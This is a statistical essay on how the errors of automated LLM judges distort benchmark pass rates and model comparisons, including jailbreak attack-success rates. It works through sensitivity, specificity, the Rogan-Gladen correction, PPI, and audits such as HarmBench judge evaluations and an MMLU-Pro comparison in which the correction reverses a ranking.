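The developer calls the twelve cases a sanity check, and the set works well as one. A judge that passes everything, or one whose output the software always misreads as a failure, gets only six of twelve right and so always fails the 75% check. A judge that guesses at random passes it only 7% of the time. The set also takes little compute to rerun when someone changes the judge's prompt or model, because the answers already exist and only the judge has to run.

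Choosing the answers by hand is an advantage because a random dozen from a model that passes 90% of the time would contain no failing answers 28% of the time, and false passes can't be detected without failing answers. The developer's set always includes outright capitulations, and he treats any mistake the judge makes on one as a warning sign.

A small set of gold labels usually exposes a judge's common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects 20% of answers like those in the set, there is a 93% chance that at least one of twelve independently chosen answers will expose it. If it affects 5%, the chance is 46%. An evaluator who reads the judge's explanation for a wrong verdict may find the fault and fix the prompt without knowing the judge's accuracy.

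## Two equally safe models with different scores

A judge's errors alone could make two equally safe models' scores differ widely, even with enough gold labels to estimate its accuracy on each model to within a percentage point. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each comply with half of the harmful requests they receive, and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems' answers. On average, the judge reports an attack success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second.

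The judge's error rates follow from these figures. Let h be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. Since half the answers are harmful,

attack success rate = 0.5h + 0.5f

accuracy = 0.5h + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.8.

The second equation gives h − f = 0.6 for both systems. For the first system h + f = 0.92, so h is 0.76 and f is 0.16. For the second h + f = 1.20, so h is 0.90 and f is 0.30. A harmless answer counts as a pass, so sensitivity is 1 − f and specificity is h. In 100 answers from each system, the judge makes these mistakes on average:

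| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Passing answers wrongly failed | 8 | 15 |
| Failing answers wrongly passed | 12 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed pass rate | 54% | 40% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. On the first system, 12 of them raise the pass rate and 8 lower it, so the score is 4 points too high. On the second, 5 raise it and 15 lower it, so the score is 10 points too low. The 14-point gap between the scores comes entirely from the direction of the mistakes, which accuracy does not measure.

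Youden's J doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.60 for both systems. The judge is equally good at telling good answers from bad ones in the two cases, but it is stricter with the second system and fails more of its answers of both kinds. In the formula for the observed rate, the first system's score is 0.24 + 0.60 × true rate and the second's is 0.10 + 0.60 × true rate. The second system therefore loses 14 points at any true rate the two might share, and it would have to be truly better by 23 points just to draw level. Chouldechova and colleagues add that equal AUC is no protection. (AUC is the chance that a judge gives a random harmful answer a higher harm score than a random harmless one.)

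For a judge error of 20%, the limits e and 2e are 20 and 40 points, and the false gap is smaller than both. A reader who dismissed every gap below 20 points would be right here, but only by luck, because the 20-point limit assumes that the judge errs in only one direction, and this judge errs in both.

When a judge's error rates differ between two equally safe systems, collecting more prompts makes a significance test more likely to find a false difference. Bross showed that the test keeps its 5% false alarm rate when the error rates are the same for both systems. With the unequal rates in the example, the test has an 80% chance of finding a difference with about 200 separately drawn prompts per system, and would find one almost every time with 1,000.

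### Replies that judges misread

Chouldechova and colleagues cite several signs that judges treat models differently. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of replying safely, which both their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge often marked as harmful. They rarely saw this mistake with other models.

In the same experiments, two judges ranked Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. The rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. A judge with equal error rates on both models preserves their true order on average if J is above zero, so at least one of these judges must have had different error rates on the two models, unless chance explains the reversal.

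The evidence on answer length is less direct. The HarmBench paper, which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests, reports that attack success rates fall as models write longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors cause the drop, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer would rarely make it harmless. If they are right, a wordy model could look safer than a terse one that complies just as often.

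*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, shows how style can mislead a judge. Human annotators labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had answered. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 wrongly flagged replies, the model clearly refused, then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. A model that refuses this way would therefore score worse than an equally safe model that refuses in one sentence.

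The paper concludes that its method's benefit is, if anything, underestimated. This holds if false alarms occur at least as often on the method's replies as on the comparison replies, but the pooled counts do not establish that. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that found a stronger effect of tone, with an apology at the start of an answer shifting judges' preferences by up to 98%.

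Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure and report a judge's performance separately for each system, and also for each attack method when they compare methods. Where the error rates differ significantly, they advise a statistical correction. They found that jailbreaking studies rarely make such checks, and they warn that using the same judge, prompts and settings throughout does not make up for omitting them. The reported measures need to include sensitivity and specificity, because these can differ between systems even when accuracy is the same, as in their example, where it is 80% for both.

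### A human audit of four safety judges

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests and collected answers from four open-weight models, Gemma 1B, Gemma 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B (sizes in billions of parameters). The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier. People rated each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 and above as harmful. The team rated 2,370 answers itself, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz rated another 4,272. When the team reviewed 90 of their assignments, it agreed with 95% of the labels.

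To compare the judges, the team selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack. When the models received undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. With this even split, J is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. The judge's verdicts on these answers therefore carried almost no information about either model.

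The 13-point difference between the models is less certain than the low accuracy. If the answers were spread evenly over the four models and five attacks, each combination had about 137 answers, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 1 to 25 points. This pair was also chosen as an example from many. Averaged over judges and attacks, accuracy was slightly lower on smaller models' answers.

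Moving the judges' cut-off between safe and harmful would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Asking several judges would not have helped much either, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. An evaluator who checks one judge against another can therefore miss mistakes that both make.

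The answers in this audit were harder to judge than ordinary benchmark output. Most answers to harmful requests are plain refusals, so to save effort the team first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and sent only the answers it flagged to human reviewers, which removed most of the easy cases. Suppose a judge marks 900 plain refusals correctly and gets half of another 100 answers right. Its accuracy is 95% on all 1,000 answers and 50% on the 100 harder ones. The screening also removed any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit did not test the other judges on those.

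In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested one automatic grading pipeline on two samples to measure how much the choice of answers matters. The pipeline's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, was 0.67 on a sample with many difficult answers and 0.92 on a balanced one. Difficult answers matter to a comparison because one model may give many more of them than another.

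Some figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are inconsistent. The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, though the two batches add up to 6,642. It gives average judge accuracy as both 57% and 53%. Most importantly, it reports that people rated 1,437 answers harmful, or 78% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's alarms were false if 22% is right, compared with about one in five if 78% is right. The paper also reports that higher ratings on the 1-to-5 scale were less common, which fits 22%.

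False alarms distort scores more when testers collect many answers to each request and count a success if the judge flags any of them. If each answer has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the mistakes are independent, 392 harmless answers would produce at least one false alarm 98% of the time. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relies on this kind of repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's alarms that were correct. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing one attempt per request with 392, the number in one study they examined, would be misleading even with a perfect judge. A model that complies 1% of the time would score 1% with one attempt per request and 98% with 392.

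### Error rates model by model

A judge's errors also vary by model on answers that no other judge has filtered. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used GPT-5-mini to sort texts by nine language models into hateful, not hateful and refused. They checked 100 randomly chosen texts from each model by hand. The judge agreed with the human label on 88% of all 900, but its disagreements were far from evenly spread:

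| Model that wrote the texts | Judge's label differs from the human's |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 17% |
| Dolly | 22% |
| OPT | 36% |

Sampling error cannot explain this range. The Wilson interval for 36 in 100 runs from 27% to 46%, and the interval for 0 in 100 ends below 4%. OPT was also the hardest model to judge on an older set of human-labelled texts, where the judge's disagreement ranged from 6.2% for GPT-3.5 to 28.9% for OPT.

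The judge also made different kinds of mistakes on different models. With OPT, it mostly marked harmless texts as hateful, which inflates that model's share of hateful texts. With GPT-4, every mistake was a refusal that the judge labelled "not hateful", so even a 17% error rate would not affect a comparison of the shares of hateful texts. The judge's error rate varied partly because the models gave different mixes of answers. For each of the two models it judged without error, it marked 83% of the texts as refusals, which are easy to recognise.

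Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separated the judge's errors from the mix by looking at failed and successful attempts separately, task by task. He took 35 coding agents (language models that edit software on their own), all built on the same framework, and their attempts to fix 250 real software problems. Automated tests showed whether each fix worked. Three judges, who saw the problem and the fix but not the test results, accepted very different shares of the agents' failed fixes:

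| Judge | Lowest for any agent | Median agent | Highest for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 40.0% | 69.0% |

The extremes are partly noise because the best agents left few failures to judge. But even when Li compared failures on the same problems, the judges accepted more capable agents' failures more often, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. They also recognised a larger share of those agents' successes, though this share rose more slowly than false acceptance. Judge error usually shrinks a true gap between agents, but these differences in error favour the stronger agent, so they can offset the shrinkage or even widen the gap.

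One of Li's comparisons is close to a real case of two equally good systems with different scores. When the developers of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its framework and increased the model's effort, the share of problems solved changed by −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to 4.4). But the measured gain was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals excluded zero.

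Across 20 such pairs of successive versions and three judges, the judged difference was off by 3.8 points on average and 11.6 at most. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge found an improvement that the tests could not establish, and in 3 it missed one that they could. No judge turned a significant improvement into a significant decline. The judged difference had the wrong sign in 11 comparisons, but in Li's simulations a judge with equal error rates on both versions produced about as many. The judges mainly created false confidence about small differences, but they still ranked the 35 agents roughly correctly.

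Li's reference labels come from software tests, which can be wrong, but expert labels on web-browsing agents show a similar pattern. Fifteen automatic evaluators, 14 of them language models, judged 1,106 attempts by four agents. All 15 wrongly accepted failed attempts by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failed attempts on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. They accepted failures by the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. Four agents are too few to establish a trend with capability, and the effect on decisions was mild.

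Self-preference explains little of this. A Claude judge was 5.7 points more lenient towards Claude's failures than towards other agents', but the Llama judge was 7.9 points harsher towards Llama's. In a third dataset, of customer-service agents, a judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the task's scoring ignores. Fiedler found a judge whose J differed enough between Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to reverse their corrected ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

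Small audits can miss such differences. Crayton compared follow-up prompts rather than models, measuring how often models made claims about invented films, cities and scientists after each prompt. In 288 answers, the grading pipeline's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% after one prompt to 33.3% after another. These rates come from only 38 and 21 answers, and a test across all six prompts did not rule out equal rates. Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 truly negative answers in each group.

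Crayton also measured the error in the gap itself. He took 300 model-question pairs, each answered after two different prompts, and labelled all the answers a second time. The pipeline found a gap of 9.3 points between the prompts, which was 7.0 points more than the 2.3 found with the second labels (95% interval for the difference, 1.3 to 12.8). Two other gaps kept their direction. The second labels came from another language model, so the result shows that the graders disagreed but not which was right. With human labels, the same design would measure the error in the gap between two models that answer the same prompts, and the evaluator would not have to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

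## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the observed pass rate to the true one. The observed rate p equals (1 − q0) + J × true rate, so solving for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (p + q0 − 1) / J.

Subtracting 1 − q0 removes the pass rate that the judge would give a model whose answers all fail, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.92, an observed pass rate of 83.6% becomes (0.836 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.84 = 90%, which is the true rate in the first example above.

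Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Lee and colleagues apply the correction to language-model judges in an ICML 2026 paper. They estimate q0 and q1 from a gold set and add an interval that accounts for the gold set's small size.

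### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected rate, written r below, depends on three estimates, and each adds a term to its variance (the square of its standard error):

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + r² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Here n is the number of test items, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of gold answers that truly fail and pass. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the observed rate. The second comes from estimating specificity on m0 failing answers, and its weight is (1 − r)² because specificity affects only the answers that fail, which are a share 1 − r of the total. The third term accounts in the same way for estimating sensitivity on m1 passing answers. Dividing by J² enlarges all three terms, so when J is 0.5 the standard error is twice what the three terms alone would give.

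Only the first term contains n. An evaluator can run the judge on a million more answers and shrink that term almost to nothing, but the judge's verdicts on unlabelled answers don't show which of them are wrong. For the judge with 0.92 on both rates and a model that truly passes 90% of the time, the formula gives these 95% margins, with half the gold labels on passing answers and half on failing ones:

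| Test items | Margin with 200 gold labels | Margin with 800 gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10.4 points | ±9.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±6.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±5.8 points | ±3.0 points |
| Unlimited | ±5.7 points | ±2.9 points |

With 200 gold labels, going beyond 1,000 test items gains almost nothing.

A few labels can dominate the result, as a medical example shows. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the results of a rapid HIV test taken by 225 pregnant participants in an East African study. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, which lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. The specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive,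 and its uncertainty accounts for about four fifths of the variance.

### How to divide the gold labels

The weights in the formula also show which gold labels are worth most. For a model that passes 90% of the time, an error in the estimated sensitivity moves the corrected rate nine times as far as an equal error in the specificity, so the evaluator should spend most labels on passing answers. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges whose error rates are low:

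m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

The first factor is the ratio of failures to passes among the judge's verdicts. The second shifts labels towards the kind of answer the judge gets wrong more often. The evaluator doesn't know the error rates in advance, so they first label a pilot set, such as ten answers of each kind, estimate the rates from it, and use them to divide the remaining labels.

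In the example, the rule assigns 167 of the 200 labels to passing answers and 33 to failing ones. With unlimited test items, this reduces the margin of error from ±5.7 points, the margin for an equal split, to ±4.5. An equal split would need about 320 labels to reach ±4.5.

The rule assumes that an evaluator can choose how many passing and failing gold answers to collect, but nobody knows whether an answer passes until someone has labelled it. To find 100 failing answers from this model, a labeller would have to read about 1,000. Searching only the answers that the judge failed would save work, but it would make the specificity look perfect because it would leave out every failing answer that the judge passed. A random sample of 200 answers from this model would contain about 180 passes and 20 failures, which is the best possible split for a judge with equal error rates.

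### An interval for small gold sets

The variance formula is unreliable when a gold set is small. On the claude-evals sycophancy set, for example, the judge caught all six failing answers, so q0(1 − q0) is zero and the formula includes no uncertainty about the specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* attributes the poor performance of Rogan and Gladen's interval to its normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later interval by Lang and Reiczigel (2014), which first adds one correct and one wrong verdict to each half of the gold set. This method also shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts off any part below 0% or above 100%.

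To show how many labels this takes, Lee and colleagues assume a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, an observed pass rate of 30% and unlimited test items. They report that an interval narrower than 10 points needs about 200 gold labels, split equally. That seems too low, because their printed formula gives an interval from 0% to 13% at 200 labels. The width drops below 10 points only at about 360 labels, or about 240 with their better split.

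The example is also unusually favourable. This judge passes 30% of failing answers, so an observed pass rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero, and the cut-off at zero removes the lower half of the interval. If the observed rate were 50%, the corrected rate would be 33%, and a ten-point interval would require nearly 900 equally split labels.

### The correction on twelve labels

The sycophancy judge's estimated sensitivity is 5/6 and its estimated specificity is 1, so J is 5/6. Correcting the developer's illustrative score of 90% gives

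(0.90 + 1 − 1) / (5/6) = 1.08,

a pass rate of 108%. As Edwards and colleagues explain, impossible values arise when no true rate could have produced the observed one with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. With these estimates, the highest possible observed rate is 83.3%. Low rates cause the opposite problem. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about Covid antibody surveys, note that the correction often yields negative estimates of how common a disease is.

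Correcting an observed 70% gives 84%, which is a possible pass rate, but the interval around it is very wide. After the extra verdicts are added, the sensitivity is 6/8 and the specificity is 7/8, so J is 0.625 and the corrected rate is 92%. The shift adds 15.7 points to that rate and the margin is 44.3 points either way, so the interval runs from 63.5% to 152%, which is cut off at 100%. This assumes unlimited test items. With 100 items, the lower end would be 60%, so judging more items could raise it by only about three points.

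For the observed 90%, the same calculation gives an interval of 89% to 209%, which is cut off at 100%. A narrow interval that ends at the 100% limit may reflect only a disagreement between the gold set and the test results, rather than a precise estimate.

With so few labels, an evaluator may do better to leave a single score uncorrected. The judge with 0.92 on both rates understates a true rate of 90% by 6.4 points. Even with unlimited test items and the best split, reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 6.4 points takes about 25 gold labels. With fewer labels, the correction typically adds more error than it removes.

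### Simulations and Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the method with 200 gold labels, split equally, in the same simulations of a lenient judge where the ordinary intervals had failed. At each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, the corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Simulations with other judges and with 500 gold labels gave similar results.

They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. They estimated the win rates of six models, where a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the votes as the gold set and held back the rest to check the result. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the intervals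 contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and some neighbouring models in the true ranking were only about six points apart.

With three other judges, Lee and colleagues counted how often the estimates put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Share of votes used as gold labels | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
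| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's errors rarely changed the order of the models, so a correction based on few gold labels mostly added noise. With four times as many gold labels, the correction helped. An evaluator with one judge and one small gold set can't tell from the corrected scores alone whether the correction helped or mostly added noise.

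### When human labels alone do better

Gold labels already show how often a model passes, if the gold answers are a random sample of its output. An evaluator could simply report that share and drop the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the variance of this estimate with the variance of the corrected rate, assuming the same number of human labels and unlimited test items. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the corrected rate is more precise only when the true rate lies within

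√( 1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²) )

of 50%. For a q below about 0.854 no true rate qualifies. At 0.92 the range runs from 12% to 88%, so for a model that passes 90% of the time, the labels alone do better. The reason is that their sampling error shrinks when nearly all answers pass, whereas the corrected rate's error, for a judge like this one, stays the same at every true rate. Many safety benchmarks report pass rates in the region where human labels have the advantage.

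Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although stronger judges came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, so whether the condition holds depends on the task as well as the judge.

Newer methods use the gold labels in both ways. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the judge's pass rate on the test items and subtracts the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the gold set. If the judge passes 80% of the gold answers and humans pass 85%, PPI adds five points to the judge's rate on the test items. A tuned version, PPI++, starts with the human pass rate on the gold set and adds a fraction of the judge's rate on the test items minus its rate on the gold set. If the judge is useless, that fraction is near zero and the judge's verdicts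 have little effect on the estimate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that beats chance, and that with pass-or-fail labels no standard method beats the tuned version. For 200 randomly drawn gold labels, unlimited test items and a judge with 0.92 on both rates, its formulas give these standard errors:

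| Method | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| PPI | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |

The difference is much larger with weak judges. The same paper used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair and a tenth of them used as gold labels. The two judges had J values from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide on average, which leaves most win rates possible. The PPI++ intervals averaged 27 to 30 points. But the ordinary formula would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels in each gold set alone, so adding these judges did not make the estimates more precise.

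### Gold sets with a different pass rate

Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the share of passing answers differs between the gold set and the test items. A different share does not change the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but it does change how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the true rate on average. With their lenient judge and a true pass rate of 50%, the PPI estimate is ten points too high if 75% of the gold set passes and ten points too low if 25% passes. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is correct on average in both cases.

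*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) supports this, although it promotes a competing method that calibrates a judge's scores against human labels. That method needed fewer labels, but its estimates ranged from 14 points too low to 14 points too high as the share of passing gold answers rose from 30% to 70%. The Rogan-Gladen correction was off by less than 0.7 points on average.

This matters for sets like the one in claude-evals, where the developer chose about half the answers to be failures. The judge passed five of the twelve answers and the developer passed six, so PPI would add 8.3 points to every model's score. If the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity were right, a model with a true pass rate of 90% would need a correction of 15 points.

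The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates on passing and failing answers are the same in the gold set as in the test set. If those rates depend on length, for example, a gold set of short answers gives the wrong correction for a model that writes long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate, and averaging the results. Each group then needs enough gold labels of its own.

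### Bronze and gold assessors

Search-engine researchers used the same correction before language models became judges. In *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018) describe evaluations at eBay, where inexpensive "bronze" assessors marked whether search results were relevant and a "gold" assessor rechecked a sample. The bronze assessors correspond to the automated judge, and the share of relevant results corresponds to the pass rate. The researchers wanted a significance test that accounts for the assessors' mistakes. In a simulation with a true rate of 40%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 5% of the time, while the corrected interval contained it 95% of the time.

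Goldberg and colleagues also encountered impossible rates. In data from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, bronze assessors marked 52.7% of one system's results as relevant, but they had recognised only 17 of the 38 relevant documents in the gold sample. The correction would give 129%. Goldberg and colleagues instead choose the most probable set of values that keeps the true rate between 0% and 100%. If the sycophancy judge passed 90 of 100 test answers, this method would set the true rate to 100% and pool the test answers with the six passing gold answers, raising the estimated sensitivity from 5/6 (83%) to 95/106 (90%).

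At eBay, the share of top-three search results that bronze assessors judged relevant rose from 62.6% in January 2015 to 63.9% in February, with a p-value of 0.011 (the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed). The gold assessor then rechecked 143 verdicts. The bronze assessors had been right on 43 of the 59 results the gold assessor judged relevant and 67 of the 84 judged irrelevant. Correcting for these errors raised the rates to 80.5% and 82.8%. The gap nearly doubled, but each rate's standard error rose from less than half a percentage point to about nine points, and the p-value rose to 0.841. More than 99% of each corrected rate's variance came from the 143 gold labels, and the rest came from sampling error in the roughly 31,000 judged results.

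Goldberg and colleagues concluded that the apparent improvement was illusory. However, they combined the two standard errors as if each month had its own gold set, when they had used the same 143 labels to correct both rates. An error in the estimated specificity shifts both corrected rates in the same direction, so it mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the assessors erred at the same rates in both months, the p-value of 0.841 greatly understates the evidence for a change.

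## A correction that reversed the ranking of two models

If the eBay assessors erred at the same rates in both months, the one gold set was enough to correct both. Anyone who compares language models can take the same shortcut. They label one model's answers, estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from them, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to every model with those two numbers. For the gap between two models, this amounts to dividing by J:

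corrected gap = observed gap / J.

A gold set used this way is shared across models. A model-specific gold set contains one model's answers and corrects only that model's scores, so every new model needs new labels.

Dividing by a positive J cannot change which model leads, but it enlarges the observed gap, including any part caused by the judge's errors. Fiedler compared two models on questions with known answers to measure how much error this can introduce.

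### A comparison with an answer key

The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which Fiedler chose because they perform about equally well on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. An answer passes if its final letter matches the key, so the true pass rates are known exactly. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each question and the model's reasoning with the final letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. Hiding the letter makes the judges' task harder than most grading. It also means a judge is counted as wrong if it rejects a correct answer because the reasoning is faulty.

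He randomly assigned a third of the questions to the gold set and used the rest as test questions. That gave 239 gold and 478 test questions in biology, and 430 and 860 in mathematics. The shared correction used only Qwen's gold answers, as if Qwen were an established model with labels and Gemma 3 a new model without any. For the intervals, he redrew the gold and test questions with replacement 10,000 times, recalculated the gap each time and took the middle 95% of the results. He redrew both models' answers to a test question together, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

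With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Method | Gold labels in biology | Biology (true gap +4.8) | Mathematics (true gap +0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap, no correction | 0 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared gold set | 239 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
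| Rogan-Gladen, model-specific | 478 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, model-specific | about 239 | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, model-specific | 478 | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

Gemma 3 was better than Qwen in biology, but the judge scored it well behind, and the shared correction nearly tripled the deficit. The corrected estimate of Gemma 3's pass rate was 24.4%, although the model answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly. The intervals for both estimates of the difference exclude zero, so an evaluator would have reported a significant lead for the wrong model. In mathematics the two models were practically tied, but the judge's scores gave Qwen a significant lead, and the correction doubled it. Gemma 4 31B produced the same pattern in both subjects, where the shared correction gave differences of −21.8 points in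 biology and −5.7 in mathematics.

### How a mismatch grows

Mistral Large's verdicts on the biology gold answers account for most of the error. Fiedler reports rates, and these are the counts that reproduce them in a gold set of 239:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge passed | 144 of 193 | 161 of 163 |
| Wrong answers that the judge failed | 16 of 46 | 30 of 76 |
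| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 |

The judge passed most wrong answers from both models, but it mainly differed in how it treated right answers, rejecting a quarter of Gemma 3's and almost none of Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B, a judge from the same family as Gemma 3, passed the same number of Gemma 3's right answers (144 of 193), so it was no more lenient on them. This match suggests that the rejections come from how Gemma 3 writes its answers rather than from a quirk of one judge. Perhaps some answers contained too little reasoning once the letter was removed, though nobody has checked this.

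When Qwen's error rates are used to correct Gemma 3's pass rate, Fiedler shows that the resulting bias is

[ true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity ] / J,

where the true rate is Gemma 3's, the differences are Gemma 3's value minus Qwen's, and J is Qwen's. The part in square brackets is the false gap that unequal error rates create between two equally good models. The correction divides it by J, which makes it larger. For biology this gives

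(0.766 × −0.242 − 0.234 × −0.047) / 0.382 = −0.46,

a bias of −46 points. Added to a true gap of +4.8, it predicts a corrected gap of about −41. The actual figure was −33.0, because the judge's behaviour on the test items differed somewhat from its behaviour on the gold answers. With a J of 0.9 in the denominator, the same mismatch would have produced a bias of 19 points.

The mismatch was much smaller in mathematics. Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity were each 0.06 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and the effects of these two differences partly offset each other. Fiedler calculates a bias of −5.4 points, which accounts for most of the roughly seven points by which the shared correction understated Gemma 3's score. He attributes the rest to chance in the gold set.

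Giving each model its own gold set removes this bias, but the Rogan-Gladen correction then divides Gemma 3's result by a J of 0.094, which multiplies every sampling error by more than ten. The 95% interval for that J runs from −0.06 to 0.25, so many of the redrawn gold sets gave a J close to zero, and the interval for Gemma 3's corrected pass rate ran from 0% to 100%.

### Whether a limit based on judge error would have helped

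The eight-point rule in claude-evals dismisses any gap smaller than the judge error e. When a judge can make both kinds of mistake, the safe limit is 2e. The published sensitivities and specificities, combined with the true pass rates, show how often each judge erred on each model, including in two further subjects, law and engineering:

| Subject and judge | Error on Gemma 3 | Error on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Observed gap | Gap after shared correction |
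|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 34.7% | 17.9% | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 32.7% | 14.4% | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 21.2% | 15.3% | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 15.2% | 12.5% | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
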